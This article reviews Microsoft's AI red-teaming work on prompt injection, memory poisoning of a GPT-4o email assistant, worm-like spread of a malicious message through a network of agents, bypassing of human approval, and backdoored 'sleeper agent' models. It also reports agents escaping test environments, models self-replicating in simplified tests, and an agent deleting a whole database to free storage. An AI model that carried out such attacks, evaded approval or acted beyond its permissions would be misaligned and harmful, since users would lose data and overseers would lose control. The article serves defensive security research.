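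That advantage may not last. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes a system that proposes new attack techniques as well as carrying out old ones. The system succeeded 75% of the time using only techniques that people had devised, and 78% of the time using only its own, so its ideas were about as useful as the human ones. With both, it succeeded 82% of the time according to one part of the paper and 86% according to another. Models have also improved a great deal since then.

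So the case for using people is now weaker for finding a way past a model's defences than for deciding which harms to look for and whether an answer is harmful. Microsoft's hiring is consistent with this, since its red team includes a psychologist, a linguist and a bioweapons specialist, who together cover all three of the paper's reasons for keeping people.

Microsoft is also looking for such knowledge elsewhere. Siva Kumar, the team's founder, wrote in Microsoft's post on the External Red Team Alliance that outside expertise is often "essential" to red teaming. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, quoted in the announcement, said that more capable models create new risks, particularly in low-resource settings. The four-language test of Phi-3.5 could not cover those settings.

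Microsoft's gifts to university labs are modest. Pistorius (2026) reports in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* that Tseng's lab at the University of Washington received $25,000, and NYU (2026) announced a gift of the same size to its Alignment Research Group. If all 18 university labs received that much, Microsoft gave them $450,000 in total. The gifts are unrestricted, so the NYU group can use its money to study the longer-term effects of highly capable AI systems.

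## Which failures are old security problems, and which are new?

A product that contains a language model can still fail in the ways software has failed for decades. The 2025 paper's seventh lesson is that language models amplify these old risks and add new ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues locate most of the old risks in the system around the model and most of the new ones in the model itself. They think discussions of AI security too often overlook the old ones.

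Westerhoff went a little further on Microsoft Research's podcast six months later, saying that "a lot of the things that we talk about are traditional security vulnerabilities", with the same impacts as before. She therefore wants AI added to the frameworks that security staff and executives already trust, such as those from MITRE and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), rather than a separate AI security industry.

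"A lot" is hard to check because neither Westerhoff nor the paper gives a count. Only one of the paper's five case studies is a conventional security hole, but the cases were chosen to illustrate the paper's lessons, so that proportion is weak evidence of how common such holes are.

### Old flaws in AI products

Some flaws have nothing to do with how a model behaves. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention outdated components, passwords left in source code and weak encryption. They also cite research by Weiss and others showing that an eavesdropper who intercepted encrypted answers from GPT-4 or Microsoft Copilot could reconstruct them from the lengths of the tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes. The fault was in how the products sent their answers, so retraining the model would not have helped.

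The team's example is a product that used generative AI to process video. It relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a free program for handling video files. That version had a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an attacker make a server send requests on the attacker's behalf, including to machines that outsiders can't reach. Someone could have uploaded a specially made video to reach the service's internal resources and gain privileges that no customer should have.

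The developers made two changes that didn't involve the model. They updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment with no access to network resources. The update fixed this vulnerability, and the isolation should limit the damage if somebody finds another.

### Why hidden instructions are a new problem

Indirect prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a website form and the database runs them. The host of Talk Python pointed out to Westerhoff and Lutz that programmers have a straightforward fix for SQL injection. They can send the user's text separately from the command, so the database treats it only as data.

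Language models have no such separation. The designer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of an email all reach the model as text. The model is trained to follow instructions, but it often fails to distinguish those it should follow from those it shouldn't. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore advise designers to assume that a model given untrusted text could produce any output, including any private information it has also been given.

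The paper suggests two defences. Developers can clean incoming text before the model reads it, and they can train the model on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the designer's instructions above anything in a document. According to the paper, better protection will probably need both, but such techniques can only reduce the risk.

This qualifies Westerhoff's point about familiar impacts. Data theft is an old impact, but the weakness behind it, which engineers have to repair, is new. They could fix the video product by installing a newer version of FFmpeg, but they have no update that stops a model from ever mistaking data for instructions.

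Westerhoff expects the problem to grow with every connected tool and data source, because the possible attacks multiply. If an assistant reads from three sources and can use four tools, an attacker has 12 combinations of a place to hide an instruction and a tool to misuse. With six sources and eight tools, there are 48.

The advice on the podcast was to limit what data the model can reach and specify which tools may work on which data. Westerhoff added that safeguards should match the impact of an action. For example, an agent with access to someone's finances might search for a holiday by itself, but a person should probably approve the booking. These measures limit what a hidden instruction can achieve, though a model may still obey it.

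### The 2025 taxonomy of agent failures

In April 2025 the team published *Taxonomy of Failure Modes in Agentic AI Systems*, a Microsoft whitepaper that lists ways agents can fail. According to Microsoft, Pete Bryan led the work and Giorgio Severi led its case study. Westerhoff is a listed contributor.

The team began with failures it had found in Microsoft's own agents. It then asked other groups at the company to check and refine the list, and interviewed outside developers of agents. The resulting taxonomy has 27 failure modes, which the team sorted in two ways. A security failure compromises a system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, while a safety failure typically harms users or society. A "novel" failure occurs only in agents, and an "existing" one also occurs in other AI systems.

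| | Security | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 6 failure modes, such as a malicious agent that other agents mistake for a legitimate one | 4 failure modes, such as an agent that puts its task ahead of people's safety |
| Existing | 10 failure modes, such as indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning | 7 failure modes, such as hallucinations and amplified bias |

Indirect prompt injection counts as "existing" here because chatbots already had the problem, although it is new compared with ordinary software. The 17 existing failure modes only weakly support Westerhoff's view, because many of them are problems of earlier AI systems and a list of categories doesn't show how often each failure happens.

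Some of the novel failures can happen without an attacker. In one hypothetical scenario from the whitepaper, an agent that adds new entries to a database runs low on storage and deletes all the old entries to make room. A conventional security review might find nothing wrong with this agent, since it has permission to do everything it does.

### Poisoning an agent's memory

In the case study, Bryan and colleagues built an email assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4o that kept a memory between tasks and decided for itself what to store there. It could respond to an email, ignore it or notify the user. Before the test began, the assistant received one email secretly meant to make it remember to forward messages about the company's internal code to an outsider.

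The researchers then sent 30 ordinary emails, ten for each of the three actions. The ten that called for a response were all about internal code, and the attack succeeded on four of them. It failed on the other six because the assistant didn't check its memory before answering, not because a defence worked. When the researchers changed the assistant's standing instructions to make it check its memory, the success rate rose to more than 80%.

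The test covered only one model in one assistant, and it was too small to give a precise rate. Four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. But the researchers' explanation for the increase is convincing. It points to a difficult tradeoff for designers, because checking memory makes an assistant more useful but also made this one easier to exploit. The assistant still handled unrelated emails correctly, so its owner would have had little reason to suspect anything.

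Bryan and colleagues recommend that something outside the assistant approve every change to its memory, and that the system check memories for relevance and accuracy before the assistant acts on them. They did not test how well either measure works.

### What changed in 2026

The team revised its taxonomy in June 2026. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* names no individual authors, so its findings belong to the team and not to Westerhoff personally. The post gives four reasons for the revision:

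- Free, open-source software for building agents had spread faster than security specialists were ready for. An audit of one popular example, OpenClaw, found 512 vulnerabilities shortly after its launch.
- The Model Context Protocol (MCP) had become the usual way to connect models to tools, and researchers had published 99 vulnerabilities in MCP-related software in 2025.
- Agents that operate a computer through its screen had moved from research into real products.
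- The team had spent 12 months testing working agents, whereas much of the first version had been a forecast.

It added seven failure modes:

1. **Supply chain compromise:** a plugin or tool from a third party contains instructions that change an agent's behaviour.
2. **Goal hijacking:** instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent to another goal.
3. **Trust escalation between agents:** an agent claims an identity or permissions it doesn't have, and another agent fails to check.
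4. **Visual attacks:** something on a screen looks harmless to a person but carries instructions for an agent.
5. **Session contamination:** misleading information early in a long task biases the later steps.
6. **MCP and plugin abuse:** an attacker exploits the trust built into the connections between agents and tools.
7. **Capability disclosure:** an agent reveals its tools, instructions or internal design.

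Several of these failures are old security problems in a new form. The team compares trust escalation to the "confused deputy", a long-known flaw in which a program with special privileges misuses them for someone who lacks them. An attacker can confuse an agent this way using ordinary language. Supply chain attacks, which traditionally deliver malicious code, can deliver a malicious sentence to an agent instead. Security teams can still classify this as a supply chain risk, but a scanner that looks only for malicious code will miss the sentence.

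The year of testing confirmed some of the team's predictions and disproved others, though the post doesn't identify which were wrong. Testers bypassed human approval more consistently than they exploited any other failure. This doesn't refute Westerhoff's advice to require approval for important actions, but an approval step isn't sufficient protection. The team now recommends fixed rules for when an agent must ask for approval, and stricter approval for actions that are harder to undo.

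The testing also gave the team more reason to worry about leaks. In August 2025, Lutz told Talk Python that the team no longer saw the leak of a system prompt, a model's standing instructions from its designer, as a huge problem. Attackers would get it sooner or later, so designers should keep secrets out of it. By June 2026, the team had found that many of its most damaging attacks on agents depended on details the agents had revealed about themselves. Keeping passwords out of the prompt doesn't solve this, because a description of an agent's tools also helps an attacker.

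The post describes the frequency of failures as "high" or "very high" but gives no counts, so readers can't use it to compare success rates.

### Failures between agents

In July 2025, Microsoft Research asked Westerhoff what new tool she was looking forward to, and she instead named a method, manipulating interactions between AI systems. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) tested this method on an internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person.

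In one experiment, a single malicious message passed through all six agents in a test group, each of which disclosed private data and forwarded the message to another agent. The message circulated for over 12 minutes, until the agents reached limits on how many actions they could take. The researchers compare it to a network worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. A traditional worm exploits faulty software, but this one spread because the agents followed instructions from one another.

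Testing each agent alone would not have revealed the chain reaction. A small fraction of the agents on the platform adopted behaviours that limited how far attacks spread, but the researchers call defence an open challenge.

### Can existing frameworks cope?

Westerhoff's proposal to update existing frameworks has some precedent. In 2020, Microsoft worked with MITRE and 11 other organisations on a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, which became ATLAS. Microsoft notes that ATLAS now includes memory poisoning. But MITRE keeps ATLAS separate from ATT&CK, its catalogue of conventional attacks. This is a compromise between Westerhoff's proposal and a fresh start, because an established organisation covers the new attacks but does so in a new catalogue.

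Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said on the same podcast episode as Westerhoff that the main security frameworks come down to five tasks: work out what matters most, protect the perimeter, detect intruders, limit the damage and recover. Four of these apply to agents without much change. Protecting the perimeter is harder, because an email assistant has to accept emails from strangers to do its job, and one of those emails may contain an attack.

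So Westerhoff is probably right that organisations can keep their frameworks for deciding which harms matter and who should respond. They will still need new technical controls and people who understand how models fail.

### Two remarks from August 2025

Westerhoff told Talk Python that supply chains were "less relevant" to her team's work. The team tests products before release, so it doesn't usually examine every stage of the products' supply chains.

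The team has since taken much more interest in supply chain compromise. Its 2026 revision lists this first among seven new failures and says red teams should treat them all as mandatory. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026), a joint post from the AI Red Team and Microsoft Security Research, describes how poisoned training data or a tampered copy of a model could make a coding agent run an attacker's code. Westerhoff is not one of its five named authors.

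Testing before release may also miss this kind of tampering. A backdoored model can behave normally in standard safety tests and misbehave only when a particular phrase appears (AI News, 2026). Testers who don't know the phrase are unlikely to find it by chance. Severi, who works on the AI Red Team, used Microsoft's security blog to announce a scanner for backdoors in open-weight models.

*Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (Microsoft, 2026) reported that changing fewer than ten neurons could plant such a backdoor in a capable agent, but that advanced AI agents could spot the changes. *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (Kobie, 2026) noted that Microsoft had not yet seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

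Westerhoff also discussed autonomy. She treated agents that act without proper human control as a design problem for today, but said models that copy or edit themselves were "very much in the future".

In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole replication process in Anthropic's simplified tests. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would catch up by the end of 2026 if progress continued at its historical rate.

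Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some security steps from the tests. The results therefore show that models have much of the necessary skill, but not that a model could spread across well-defended computers. OpenAI and Anthropic have separately disclosed that some of their agents escaped test environments, but this is not evidence of self-replication because an agent can escape without copying itself.

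### Raising the cost of an attack

The 2025 paper's last lesson is that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. Bullwinkel and colleagues reject the idea that technical advances alone could guarantee safety. They cite theoretical and experimental work suggesting that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. Safety training can make that prompt harder to find, but can't guarantee that none exists.

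They therefore borrow conventional security's goal of making an attack cost more than it's worth to the attacker. Repeated testing and repair can raise that cost, as can laws that punish attackers or require better security. Westerhoff told Microsoft Research that people throughout a product's development try to push the cost of attack "higher and higher".

Agents make this harder. An attacker can send the same malicious email to thousands of people with almost no extra effort, and each success is more valuable when the agent has access to money or private files. Memory adds to that value because one successful injection can affect many later tasks. Limiting an agent's access reduces what the attacker can gain, even when the injection itself takes no effort.

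Bullwinkel and colleagues end the lesson by predicting that prompt injections will eventually become like the buffer overflows of the early 2000s, which engineers have largely brought under control but not eliminated. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data than its allotted space can hold, and the excess spills into neighbouring memory. The problem is similar to prompt injection because an attacker can use it to make the computer run data as code.

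The remedies are less alike. Engineers reduced buffer overflows partly with programming languages that check memory limits and processors that don't run code from areas reserved for data. A computer enforces these rules every time, whereas an instruction hierarchy only makes a model more likely to follow the right instructions.

Evidence since the paper came out doesn't yet support the prediction. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Its adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although the originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most. In June 2026, Microsoft's red team still found that injection through outside content was the most reliable way into an agent.

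But less than two years is a short time to judge a prediction with no deadline. A worm exploited a buffer overflow in 1988, and buffer overflows were still common more than a decade later. The comparison is most plausible for defences outside the model, such as a fixed rule that an agent can't send files to strangers, whatever instructions an email contains. Such a rule can hold even when the model is fooled, but it also stops the agent from sending a file to a stranger when its user wants it to.
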